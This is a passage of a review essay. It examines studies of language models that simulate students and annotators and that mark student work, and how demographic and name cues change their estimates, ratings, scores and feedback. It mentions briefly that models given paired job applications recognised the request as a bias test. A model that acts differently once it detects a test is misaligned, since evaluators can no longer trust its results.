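These figures are strangely low. When Li and colleagues asked for the difficulty of SAT math items, GPT-4o's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.55 and Qwen2.5-32B's had 0.56. The two studies differ in several ways, including that Li and colleagues supplied the correct answer and asked for a difficulty score instead of a percentage. Still, it is hard to see why these differences would remove the signal entirely from ten models. A mistake in matching the estimates to the items would have this effect, and someone should rule it out before relying on the comparison. If direct estimates normally do better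 than this, simulation has a smaller advantage than the comparison suggests.

NAEP items are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Acquaye and colleagues argue that a model that had memorized the national results would have done well when asked directly. This argument depends on the same near-zero figures. They also tested Gemma-2-9b on 150 math items from Eedi, a British learning platform. The correlation was 0.31, slightly above the 0.28 of a model trained on real results for that kind of item but far below Gemma-2-9b's results on NAEP.

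### Giving the simulated students names

Acquaye and colleagues then tested whether it helps to tell the simulated students apart, using Gemma-2-9b and a class of 50. In one version, each student had a random ID such as STU000142. In another, all 50 had the same first name. In a third, the names varied and came from a list of 48 that Americans associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. The list had equal numbers of names for each group and gender. The last row of the table shows the larger class without names for comparison.

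| Class | Different prompts per item | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students, no identifier | 4 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 50 students, one shared name | 4 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 50 students, IDs | 50 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 50 students, varied names | about 50 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 300 students, no identifier | 4 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The figures for one shared name are averages over many classes, each with a different name. Varied names gave the best results in every grade. The paper does not report uncertainty for the differences between versions, so small differences, such as 0.72 against 0.74 in grade 12, may be due to chance.

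Acquaye and colleagues list stereotypes, more specific prompts and other mechanisms as possible explanations for the effect of the names, and say they cannot tell which is right. They don't claim that the names brought in knowledge about the groups.

The model may write worse answers for students with some names because it associates those names with groups stereotyped as weak students. A class with names from every group would then vary more in performance and could resemble the real population more closely. In grade 12, the correlation ranged from 0.48 when every student was called Eun to 0.77 when every student was called Inaaya. But both are on the list of Asian female names, so a difference between the four groups can't explain this range. A narrower stereotype might explain it, but so might chance, since the best and worst of 48 classes would differ somewhat even if names had no effect.

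A more specific prompt, about a particular person, may make the model play the role more carefully. But this doesn't easily explain why giving all 50 students the same name was on average no better than giving them no names, since a prompt that begins "You are Inaaya" is just as specific whether or not the other 49 students are also called Inaaya.

Identifiers may help by making the answers more varied. When the 50 students have no identifiers or all share a name, they differ only in level, so the model receives just four different prompts for each item. IDs and varied names raise the number to about 50. If each prompt shifts the answers in an arbitrary direction, averaging over 50 prompts cancels more of these shifts than averaging over four. This explanation fits the results in all three grades, where both versions with about 50 prompts did better than both versions with four. It also fits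 the larger class, where six times as many replies without names gave nearly the same improvement.

The IDs are a placebo cue, because a random number can't contain information about a student's math. They produced a little under half of the improvement that varied names did. The rest of the improvement from names could still come from variety, since "STU000142" and "STU600298" probably change the answers less than "Hank" and "Xiomara" do.

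In smaller classes where every student had a different name, names from all four groups gave higher correlations than names from any single group. The correlations were 0.60 for all groups and 0.50 to 0.58 for single groups in grade 4, and 0.64 and 0.57 to 0.62 in grade 12. The differences from the best single group, the White names, were smaller than the standard deviations in both of these grades, though not in grade 8. Stereotypes about the groups could explain the higher correlations, but so could variety, because names from four groups are also more varied than names from one.

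On the present evidence, variety explains the most with the fewest assumptions. However, as printed in the paper, the prompts without identifiers also call the student "a {skill level} student", while the prompts with names and IDs only define the level. Dropping that label could account for part of the improvement over the class without identifiers.

### Why a better national average says nothing about group gaps

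Even if the names affected the model's answers through its associations with groups, the experiment could not show whether those associations were accurate, because it compares the simulated class as a whole with American students as a whole.

Suppose half of the students belong to group A and half to group B. On one item, 70 percent of A and 50 percent of B answer correctly, and on another, 40 percent of each group do. The national figures are then 60 and 40 percent. A simulation that gives 50 percent for A and 70 percent for B on the first item, and 40 percent for each on the second, matches both national figures exactly but reverses the gap between the groups on the first item.

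With two groups of equal size, the class estimate for an item is (A + B)/2, where A and B are the estimates for each group. Adding any number to A and subtracting the same number from B leaves the class estimate unchanged, and the number can be different for every item. The gap, A − B, can therefore take almost any value without affecting the correlation with national results. A higher correlation is compatible with gaps that are accurate, exaggerated, reversed or random.

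Acquaye and colleagues also compared the simulation with real results by gender. Correlations for grades 4, 8 and 12 were 0.69, 0.73 and 0.74 with the girls' results and 0.70, 0.71 and 0.74 with the boys'. These figures cannot show that the simulation tracks gender differences either, because estimates that ignored gender would correlate about equally well with both sets of results. Comparing the simulated students with female names against the real boys would be more informative. If they matched the boys as well as they matched the girls, the names would have added no information about gender.

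### A test that could decide it

NAEP's published results for different groups of students would allow a proper test of whether simulated gaps match real ones. A researcher could simulate one class with names associated with group A and another with names associated with group B, subtract one class's results from the other's on each item, and regress these predicted gaps on the real ones. Simulating two classes that differ only in their random IDs would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

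The researcher would have to decide what mix of levels to give the two classes. If both have the same mix, the names can only produce differences between students of the same level. Those differences should be compared with DIF, and on most items they should be small. To predict the whole gap, each class needs the mix of levels that its group really has. But that mix would produce a gap in the simulation even without names, so the researcher would have to run both classes again with IDs instead of names and check whether names bring the predicted gaps closer to the real ones.

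This is feasible with the class sizes that Acquaye and colleagues used. With 300 simulated students in each class and about half of them answering correctly, a predicted gap has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is far too large for judging a single item. But if the real gaps vary across the 631 items with a standard deviation of 4 points, this error gives the slope a standard error of only about 0.04.

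If the names raised the slope clearly above that of the ID classes and towards 1, the model would have some information about where the groups differ. If the named classes showed no larger a gap than the ID classes, but varied names still improved the national correlation, the improvement would probably come from the variety itself. A researcher could check this by giving the students varied details unrelated to any group, such as the color of their school's front door.

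## Demographic cues in ratings of toxicity, politeness and emotion

The closest thing to a direct test of tracking uses opinions instead of exam items. Many datasets of ratings, such as how toxic a comment is or how polite an email is, record each annotator's age, gender, race and education. If researchers ask a model to rate an email as a Black woman would, they can compare its rating with the ratings Black women actually gave. This check was not possible in most of the educational studies.

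### Early results

In 2023, *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* tested such prompts on 17 models and four tasks: judging toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance (whether a text supports or opposes something). The researchers compared the label each model gave a text without a cue with its majority label across several annotator descriptions. In the most extreme cases, with a small model called Dolly-V2, more than 80 percent of the labels changed, but no text's label changed in every model.

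The effect on accuracy was just as uneven. One model, OPT-IML, became 8 percentage points more accurate on sentiment but 5 points less accurate on the stance of news articles about global warming. Models that changed more labels did not gain more accuracy.

Some of the gains probably had little to do with the annotators. Five of the seven datasets lacked the annotators' details, so the researchers used profiles of people who had rated a different dataset. On one of these, a set of comments on news articles, accuracy still rose by 3 points for InstructGPT and 6 for OPT-IML. That gain may have come just from taking the majority answer across several slightly different prompts, as the improvement in Li and colleagues' difficulty ratings may have come just from averaging over roles.

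Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much annotators' personal details explain their ratings. For each of ten datasets, they fitted a regression that predicted ratings from these details, with a separate average for each text. The details accounted for 2.9 percent of the variation in offensiveness ratings, 1.4 percent in politeness ratings, and at most 10.6 percent in any dataset. In a survey on the 2012 US presidential election, by contrast, personal details accounted for 72 percent of the variation in votes, though these details included people's views and habits.

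The regression doesn't account for how attributes might combine, so a language model could in principle do somewhat better. Adding demographic details to prompts brought modest gains, mostly on texts where annotators disagreed often but only slightly. GPT-4 got better at predicting who would find a text ironic and worse at predicting toxicity ratings.

### Every combination of attributes

Most earlier studies tried one demographic attribute at a time or all of them together. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination. Their toxicity data has eight attributes, which makes 255 combinations. The sentiment data has nine attributes, the emotion data seven, and the politeness and offensiveness data five each. They used three wordings for every prompt and averaged the results. The five models they tested have 3 to 12 billion parameters and are much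 less capable than current ones.

Their main measure is weighted kappa, which compares a model's errors with those that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − D/D₀

D is the average squared difference between the model's rating and the person's, and D₀ is the same average after pairing the two sets of ratings at random. Kappa is 1 when the ratings always match, 0 when the model does no better than random pairing, and negative when it does worse. When kappa is 0.25, the average squared difference is three-quarters of what random pairing would give. Because the differences are squared, an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. Emotions such as anger and shame have no natural order, so the researchers used plain accuracy for the emotion task.

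On the four tasks measured by kappa, cues giving a single attribute produced 135 results, of which 72 were significantly worse than the baseline without a cue and 11 were significantly better. Mistral's kappa on toxicity rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation, and its accuracy on emotions rose from 48 to 61 percent when the prompt gave age. But race lowered Llama's kappa on politeness from 0.349 to 0.252, and field of study lowered Gemma's accuracy on emotions from 73 to 42 percent.

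The cue may not have caused all these losses, because the baseline prompts are also worded differently. In one baseline prompt, the researchers ask the model to rate the text's overall politeness. In the matching cued prompt, they ask how a person with certain attributes would rate it. Llama's kappa on politeness fell to between 0.237 and 0.282 whichever single attribute the prompt contained, so race can hardly be the main reason for its drop to 0.252. The researchers could have separated the two effects by asking how "a person" with no stated attributes would rate the text, or by adding a placebo.

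### Are one to three attributes best?

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks with one to three attributes and that the full set "never helps". Their graphs show the best kappa for each number of attributes, and the curves mostly fall as that number approaches the full set.

But the graphs compare the best of many combinations with the only combination that uses every attribute. For toxicity, there are 8 ways to choose one attribute, 56 ways to choose three and 70 ways to choose four, but only one way to choose all eight. Suppose the number of attributes made no difference, and kappa varied between combinations with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the eight single attributes would then be about 0.014 above the average and the best of the 56 combinations of three about 0.023 above it, while the full set would on average be no better than the rest. The curve would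 still rise and then fall.

A fairer comparison is between the full set and the average single attribute, since neither figure involves picking a winner. Here are the averages over the five models:

| Task | Attributes | No cue | Average single attribute | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (kappa) | 8 | 0.208 | 0.199 | 0.214 |
| Sentiment (kappa) | 9 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 0.296 |
| Politeness (kappa) | 5 | 0.370 | 0.304 | 0.298 |
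| Offensiveness (kappa) | 5 | 0.197 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| Emotion (accuracy) | 7 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.541 |

Only the sentiment results clearly support the headline claim. On sentiment, the full set of attributes did worse than the average single attribute in all five models. On toxicity it did better in all five, and on emotion it did better in four. The models were split on politeness and offensiveness.

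The full set significantly raised Qwen's kappa on toxicity, from 0.157 to 0.240, and Gemma's on politeness, from 0.372 to 0.393. But these are the only significant gains among the 20 comparisons with the baseline that use kappa, and 12 of the 20 show a significant loss. The results suggest that describing the annotator, briefly or at length, is more likely to hurt these models than to help them, though the caveat about the baseline's wording still applies.

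The best combinations may be useful for rating more comments of the same kind with the same model. But Kamruzzaman and colleagues do not report testing these combinations on ratings that were not used to select them, so the best scores are probably somewhat too high.

### Predicting which attributes will help

It would be useful to know in advance which attributes are worth including. Kamruzzaman and colleagues measured three properties of each attribute, using only the human ratings:

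- Magnitude is how much the attribute matters to a simple statistical model that predicts ratings from the annotators' details without seeing the text.
- Learnability is how well a classifier predicts the ratings when it can give each word a different weight for each group. It could learn, for instance, that a certain insult raises women's toxicity ratings more than men's.
- Coherence is how well the groups' word weights agree. It is positive if the same words matter to each group and negative if the groups react in opposite ways.

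The researchers correlated magnitude with the agreement that each attribute produced on its own, separately for each model and task, and none of the 25 correlations was significant. One correlation with learnability was significant (0.71, for Qwen on toxicity), which is about what chance would produce. On offensiveness, four of the five correlations with learnability were −0.7 or −0.8, meaning that the more learnable attributes tended to produce less agreement. But that task has only five attributes, so only a perfect ordering would be significant.

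The researchers argue that learnability helps only when coherence is high too. Race and LGBTQ status fit this idea on toxicity, where both are fairly learnable and coherent and appear in many of the best combinations. Sentiment doesn't fit it, because gender had by far the lowest coherence, at −0.63, yet was the best single attribute, or tied for best, in four of the five models. On emotion, country was more learnable and more coherent than age, but Gemma's accuracy was 47 percent with country and 69 percent with age.

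The reasoning behind coherence is also doubtful. Kamruzzaman and colleagues argue that no single persona prompt can work for groups that react in opposite ways, but each prompt describes only one annotator. If men and women react to different words, knowing the annotator's gender should help.

### When a correct shift makes agreement worse

Agreement with a group's ratings is not the same as tracking, and *LLM-as-a-Demographic* has the figures to show the difference. The researchers calculated how far each group's average rating was from the overall human average, and how far naming the group moved the models' average. Faithful cues would make the two numbers equal. These are the results for models trained to follow instructions, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

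| Group | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: cue | Politeness: people | Politeness: cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

On offensiveness, the cues contained some information. The correlation between the two columns is 0.90 and the slope is 1.4, so the models got the order of the groups roughly right but exaggerated the differences. They also produced a difference for women, who actually rated almost exactly like everyone else. On politeness, the slope is −0.5, which is worse than ignoring the cue. On the third task, rating how intimate a tweet is, the slope is 0.4. Five overlapping groups are too few for firm conclusions, and averages don't show whether the models correctly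 predicted which texts the groups disagree about.

Cues reduced agreement most in ratings of offensiveness. Asking a model to answer as a Black annotator made its ratings less similar to those of Black annotators, by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Black annotators did rate the comments as more offensive than average, so the cue moved the ratings in the right direction, but the models' ratings were already too high, and raising them took them further from everyone's. For politeness, the models' ratings started far too low, at 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so almost any increase improved agreement. The Asian cue did not reduce agreement on politeness, even though it moved the ratings in the wrong direction.

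The same could happen with exam items. Suppose 60 percent of all students and 65 percent of a strong group answer an item correctly, but a model estimates 80 percent without a cue. If naming the group raises the estimate to 85 percent, the model gets the 5-point difference right, but its error for the group grows from 15 points to 20.

### Rewording the persona or leaving it out

How a model portrays a group also depends on how the prompt conveys group membership. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, models gave less stereotyped self-descriptions when the prompt presented demographic details as an interview or implied them through a name, rather than stating them as labels. Their survey answers were also closer to the group's real answers. When asked in English to describe themselves as Hispanic people, some models answered in another language up to 10.5 percent of the time, compared with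 at most 0.8 percent for other ethnic groups.

Names are not always better, however. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which stating the attributes worked better than leaving the model to infer them from a name, and another in which irrelevant details, such as a favorite color, lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) adds another kind of cue, real conversations that people from a group had with chatbots. Such a conversation can reveal much more about a person than a label does, but it also exposes the model to a topic that the researchers did not control.

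In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Models then predicted each person's final opinion on a five-point scale. The full prompt contained the person's demographics, personality, familiarity with the topic and initial opinion. The researchers also tried leaving out the demographics.

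Removing the demographic and personality details had no consistent effect. GPT-5 mini's average prediction was off by 0.011 points with them and 0.005 points without them. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.055 and 0.073. Errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages, so the details might still have improved predictions for some individuals. But they could have helped only a little, because they hardly predicted how the real participants changed their minds.

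The initial opinion mattered far more. When the models had to guess it from the rest of the description, all six produced too few extreme opinions, and their predictions of the final opinions became clearly biased.

### From group averages to individuals

In discussing demographic labels, Alipour and colleagues warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of treating a group's average as a fact about each member. Suppose two equally large groups rate the same comment, and group membership accounts for 3 percent of the variation in their ratings. Their averages then differ by about 0.35 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the group with the higher average will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

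Research on real annotators and survey respondents suggests the same. Fröhling and colleagues cite a study in which people with the same basic demographics agreed at a kappa of only about 0.5. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) cites another in which researchers trained models to imitate individual annotators and found that demographic details alone were not enough to predict the annotators' ratings.

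A group difference can be important even if it predicts individuals poorly. With 1,000 people in each group, the gap of 0.35 standard deviations would have a standard error of only about 0.045, so the averages would clearly differ. Hu and Collier's low percentages are therefore a good reason not to predict one person's rating from a demographic label, but a much weaker reason not to estimate a group average, such as percent correct.

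### Opinions and exam items

A politeness rating has no correct value apart from what people say, whereas the percentage of a group that answers an exam item correctly is a measured fact. That percentage is also usually more precise. The data in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* contains about six ratings per text, so one group's view of a text may come from one or two people. A large exam has hundreds or thousands of answers per item, which makes it much easier to check whether a model estimates the gap between groups correctly on particular items.

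Group differences can also be far larger on tests. In a sample with equal numbers of students from Hungary and Brazil, the 2018 PISA reading gap of 0.64 standard deviations would account for about 9 percent of the variation in scores. In a similar sample from the four Chinese provinces and the Philippines, the gap would account for about 54 percent. These figures assume that the spread of scores in each country matches the OECD average. A country name can therefore help a model estimate difficulty much more than a demographic label helps one rate politeness. It is still a poor guide to individuals, since a random Brazilian student would outscore a random Hungarian one about a third of the time.

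These particular biases may not carry over to assessing math work. Models without instruction training did not show the same losses for minority groups, so the losses may come partly from how developers teach models to handle offensive content. That training has no obvious equivalent for fractions, although models may have other stereotypes about who is good at math.

The problems with baselines and selection largely apply to exam items too. A study of difficulty ratings should compare "How hard is this for students in Finland?" with "How hard is this for students?", not with a prompt that leaves students out. It should also choose its cues on one set of items and test them on another. The main ENEM results have a mild version of the selection problem, because Brant and colleagues reported each model's correlation under the best of eight prompts.

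## Cues about the student whose work is being marked

Unlike an estimate of difficulty, a mark for finished work should not depend on who the student is. If a description of the student consistently shifts the mark, that shift is an error, even if students in the group described write weaker essays on average. The essays already show that weakness, so a marker who also deducted points for the description would count it twice.

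Marking is therefore easier to check than difficulty estimation. Every essay should get the same mark whichever way the student is described, so researchers don't need real results from each group for comparison.

### The same work under two descriptions

In a matched-pair experiment, researchers submit the same piece of work twice, changing only the description of the student, and subtract one score from the other. The design comes from studies of hiring, in which researchers sent employers fictitious job applications under different names. If the difference is larger than the differences produced by repeat marking and placebo cues, at least one of the two scores is wrong, but the experiment can't show which.

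Comparisons between groups easily go wrong when the texts differ. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge job, loan and medical cases under different names. When they reworded the instructions for some of the job applications, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the Black and White names there were on different applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 once the analysis accounted for this. In the main experiment, none of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

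It also matters whether the model receives both versions together. When models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study ranked otherwise identical applications side by side, they tied them every time, whether the applications differed in race or only in a hobby or neighborhood. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models usually described a test of fairness or bias. These ties reveal little about how a model would treat the same applications if they arrived separately, as student essays normally do.

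### Race, income and school in the prompt

In the best-known marking experiment, Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the student's race, family income and school. Mentioning race raised scores, but the scores for "Black" and "White" students did not differ significantly. Income and school type made more difference. Mishra (2023), summarising the experiment in *BAIS*, reports substantial gaps between students described as low-income or attending public schools and affluent students at elite private schools.

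Warr and her co-authors call this implicit racial bias, because income and school type can hint at race. The scores directly show a bias about income and schools, which a model could have without associating either one with race. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a similar bias in an experiment where models rated economics papers higher when they were attributed to elite institutions than when the same papers were anonymous. It suggests that developers have trained models to avoid racial bias but not bias about institutions.

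The bias in ChatGPT was more likely to appear when the description changed within a single chat. A model that is given the same passage again with a new description may treat the description as the thing it is meant to respond to. Earlier marks can also affect later ones for other reasons. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of graduate students' reports, found that a model's previous marking in a conversation biased its later grades. It recommends a separate session for each submission.

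A newer study, *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* (2026), used writing by 652 adolescents. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored each student's writing out of 100 with and without a description of the student, and with and without a rubric (a list of marking criteria). The descriptions included race, gender and sexual orientation, along with an invented income level and religion.

Adding the description raised scores by 2.2 points on average. Scores rose significantly for White, Hispanic and mixed-race students, by 1.7 to 2.2 points, but not for Black or Asian students. The models may still have treated the groups alike, because a smaller group needs a larger change to reach significance. The study suggests that newer models may inflate marks for marginalized students to seem fair. But White students gained about as much as Hispanic students, so the results better fit a general leniency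 towards any student with a description. The study had no placebo description, so it is also unclear whether the demographic content mattered.

The rubric alone lowered scores by 3.0 points. With both a rubric and a description, scores were 0.5 points higher than with neither, which was not a significant difference, and the study concludes that the two effects offset each other. The description still affected scores when the models had a rubric, raising them by about 3.5 points, more than it did without one.

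### Details inside the work

A cue can also be part of the work itself. Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024) wrote a short passage about preparing for homework and changed one word, so that the student listened to either rap or classical music. Five models marked each version 50 times:

| Model | Classical | Rap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.72 | 82.52 | 2.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.96 | 77.22 | 1.74 |
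| GPT-4o | 84.70 | 83.50 | 1.20 |
| Claude Opus | 80.96 | 80.84 | 0.12 |
| Gemini | 81.43 | 81.02 | 0.41 |

Only GPT-4 Turbo's difference was statistically significant. With five models and no real effect, there would be about a 23 percent chance of at least one such result. But all five differences point the same way, which would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. Using only one passage is a larger problem, because the models might react differently to other essays or other signs of a student's background.

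*Dollar General or Whole Foods?* (2026) applied the same idea to mathematics. Eight models marked two sets of six solved problems, 30 times each. One set mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, and the other mentioned Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Each set had four correct answers, so both should have received 67 percent.

Five models showed no difference because they gave full marks every time, even though two of the six answers were wrong. Their results therefore can't show whether they would deduct marks unequally for the same errors. GPT-4o mini's difference of one point was not significant. GPT-4 Turbo scored the richer student's work 2.1 points higher, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored it 10.2 points higher.

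A difference between the two students' answers may explain the Gemini result more simply. In the examples printed with the study, the richer student's answer to a question about change is $23.03 and the poorer student's is $23.0. This may only be a misprint, but if the models were given the same text, a strict marker had a reason to mark the second answer wrong. Each of the six problems is worth almost 17 points, which is more than the whole gap.

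### When a model can guess the background

An essay may reveal something about its writer even without a description or a telling detail. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested this on 5,592 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native speaker of English, and scored the essay from 1 to 6. For both guesses, it could answer "uncertain".

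GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only about 4 to 13 percent of the essays, and those guesses were right 86 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the essay topic. It almost always guessed the writer's language background, with an accuracy of 75 to 87 percent. But on five of the six topics, 93 to 97 percent of the writers were native speakers, so labelling everyone a native speaker would have been more accurate. GPT-4o was more accurate than that rule only on the sixth topic, distance learning, where it was right about 86 percent of the time and 75 percent of the writers were native speakers.

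The researchers then compared GPT-4o's scores with those of trained human raters. Its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native than for native speakers among writers whose background it had guessed correctly, but 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers among the other writers. Gender made little difference to the scores.

The same features of an essay may have led GPT-4o both to recognize the writer as non-native and to mark the essay less accurately, without the recognition causing the error. The researchers did not control which writers it recognized, and the essays it identified correctly were probably those with the most unusual grammar and phrasing. Such essays may be harder to score whether or not the model identifies the writer as non-native. GPT-4o may also weigh language mistakes differently from human raters.

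The researchers' regression for all topics together supports this caution. It implies these average errors:

| Writer | GPT-4o guessed correctly | GPT-4o guessed wrongly or was uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speaker | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Since GPT-4o was rarely uncertain, the native speakers in the right-hand column are mostly students whom it took for non-native speakers. The marking errors for these students were also higher, so larger errors seem to go with writing that looks non-native, whoever wrote it. Either the text itself or a mistaken belief about the writer could explain this. The regression also appears to use signed errors, and the paper doesn't specify whether a positive error means a mark that is too high or too low.

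Combining the topics creates another problem, because two-thirds of the non-native writers wrote about distance learning, the topic where GPT-4o's scores were furthest from the human ones. Within that topic, the gap for correctly identified writers was 0.17 points. On two other topics, GPT-4o's errors were smaller for non-native writers.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving GPT-4o the same essay twice, once with a statement that the writer is a native speaker and once with a statement that the writer is not. If the score changed, the statement about the writer would be affecting it independently of the writing.

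### First languages and regression to the middle

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, found a related pattern with a version of Gemma-3-27B further trained on human-scored essays. The model scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, without being told the writers' first languages. The human scores were available only as low, medium or high bands. Within each band, the model gave writers with European first languages higher scores than writers with East Asian ones, by 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30 points on a scale that goes up to 5.

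Gayed offers two explanations. The model may react to features of the writing that should not affect the score, or the European essays may really be better within each band. The second is plausible because 43 percent of the European essays were in the high band, compared with 22 percent of the East Asian essays.

A rough calculation suggests that the second explanation leaves part of the gap in every band unexplained, even after allowing for chance errors in the human scores. If human scores in each region follow a bell curve that fits the shares of essays in the three bands, the European essays should be ahead by almost nothing in the low band, about 0.1 points in the medium band and 0.15 in the high band. If chance errors made up a fifth of the variation in human scores, they would widen these leads by up to 0.1 points, because an essay from the stronger group that landed in a low band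 is more likely to have been scored too low by chance.

A model can appear biased against a group without recognizing who belongs to it. In a study by the testing organization ETS, GPT-4o scored more than 13,000 essays without information about the students' race. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* reports that the average score was 2.8 from GPT-4o and 3.7 from human raters, a gap of 0.9 points. For Asian American students, the averages were 3.2 and 4.3, a gap of 1.1 points. The gap was larger because their lead over the average student shrank from 0.6 points under human raters to 0.4 under GPT-4o. The lead of any high-scoring group would shrink this way if a model's marks varied two-thirds as much as human marks.

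Newer models also tend to avoid extreme marks. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same degree class as human markers on only about half of more than 750 undergraduate essays. The models tended to give every essay a middling mark and were least accurate on the best and worst essays.

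### Changing the style and keeping the content

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, did control the text. They wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote every answer three times, once with grammar mistakes, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalize grammar, spelling, style, informal language or non-standard English.

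Both models lowered the essay scores anyway:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | −0.60 | −0.30 |

All six differences were statistically significant. In mathematics, the only significant penalty was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing. Llama deducted 0.35 points for informal language, but this could be due to chance. In programming, neither model had a significant penalty for any style.

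Jadhav and colleagues conclude that models mark objective subjects fairly and subjective ones unfairly. The mathematics result is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because the original answers were all good and both models gave nearly every answer close to full marks. A model might treat informal language differently in a partly wrong solution, where the mark depends on judging whether the student understood the method.

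An essay's argument is hard to put into slang without changing it. The researchers wrote all the versions themselves and do not report asking independent readers whether the content was still equally good. They also did not include a rewrite as formal as the original, which would have shown how much rewriting alone lowers the score. These doubts apply least to the grammar mistakes, which leave the argument mostly intact and had the smallest effect.

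The lower mark for slang was an error here because the instructions excluded style, though it would not be one if an essay teacher wanted to grade style. Anyone who relies on a similar instruction in a prompt to protect non-native writers should test whether it works.

### Why deleting names is not enough

Deleting a student's name and background from the prompt prevents the model from reacting to them and removes nothing a marker needs. But the cues in the rap and grocery examples would remain because they are in the work itself, as would the phrasing from which GPT-4o guessed first languages. Gayed's model produced different scores for European and East Asian writers without any names or labels.

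Editing the essays would remove more cues, but it could also remove what the teacher wants to assess. Correcting the grammar makes sense for a history essay graded only on its argument, but not for an English test.

### Praise and criticism

Written feedback is different from a score, because teachers may have good reasons to explain the same mistake differently to different students. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four models for comments on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They added one sentence about the student to the prompt and looked for words that became more or less common in the feedback:

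| Description | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-achieving | High-achieving | spelling, correct, unclear | strengthen, compelling, nuanced |
| English learner | No description | grammar terms such as verb and tense | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Learning disability | No description | great, easier, shorter | specific, reasoning, analysis |
| Black | White | powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear |
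| Female | Male | love, empathy, feel | specific, detail, data |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, interesting | clarity, nuanced, academic |

The essays were the same in every condition, so those attributed to English learners had no more grammar mistakes than the others. The 20 words most typical of feedback to English learners made up 4.9 percent of the counted words when the student was not described and 8.7 percent when the student was described as an English learner. For Black students, the corresponding figures were 1.0 and 2.9 percent. Describing a student as White also raised the share of words typical of feedback to Black students, but only to 1.4 percent.

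These increases are probably somewhat overestimated, because the researchers chose which words to count from the same feedback in which they counted them. Names alone, such as Lakisha or Juan, had smaller and less consistent effects. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3, which Education Week (2026) notes does not include the newest models.

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) tested some newer models, but only for gender. The prompt described the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. This changed the feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B, but had no detectable effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 or a smaller DeepSeek model. The researchers also found more suggestions that left the choice to the student (such as "you could explore") under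 male cues and more direct instructions under female cues.

Change was measured by converting each piece of feedback into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the distance between the lists. Feedback that addresses the student as Emily instead of John would count as a change on this measure, even if the advice were identical. Part of the difference between models may therefore come from how often they use the student's name.

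The reading level of feedback can also change. In the rap and classical music experiment, Claude's feedback was at a grade level of 9.2 for the classical listener and 8.3 for the rap listener. Gemini's was higher for the rap listener (10.9) than for the classical listener (10.5).

### Adaptation or lowered expectations?

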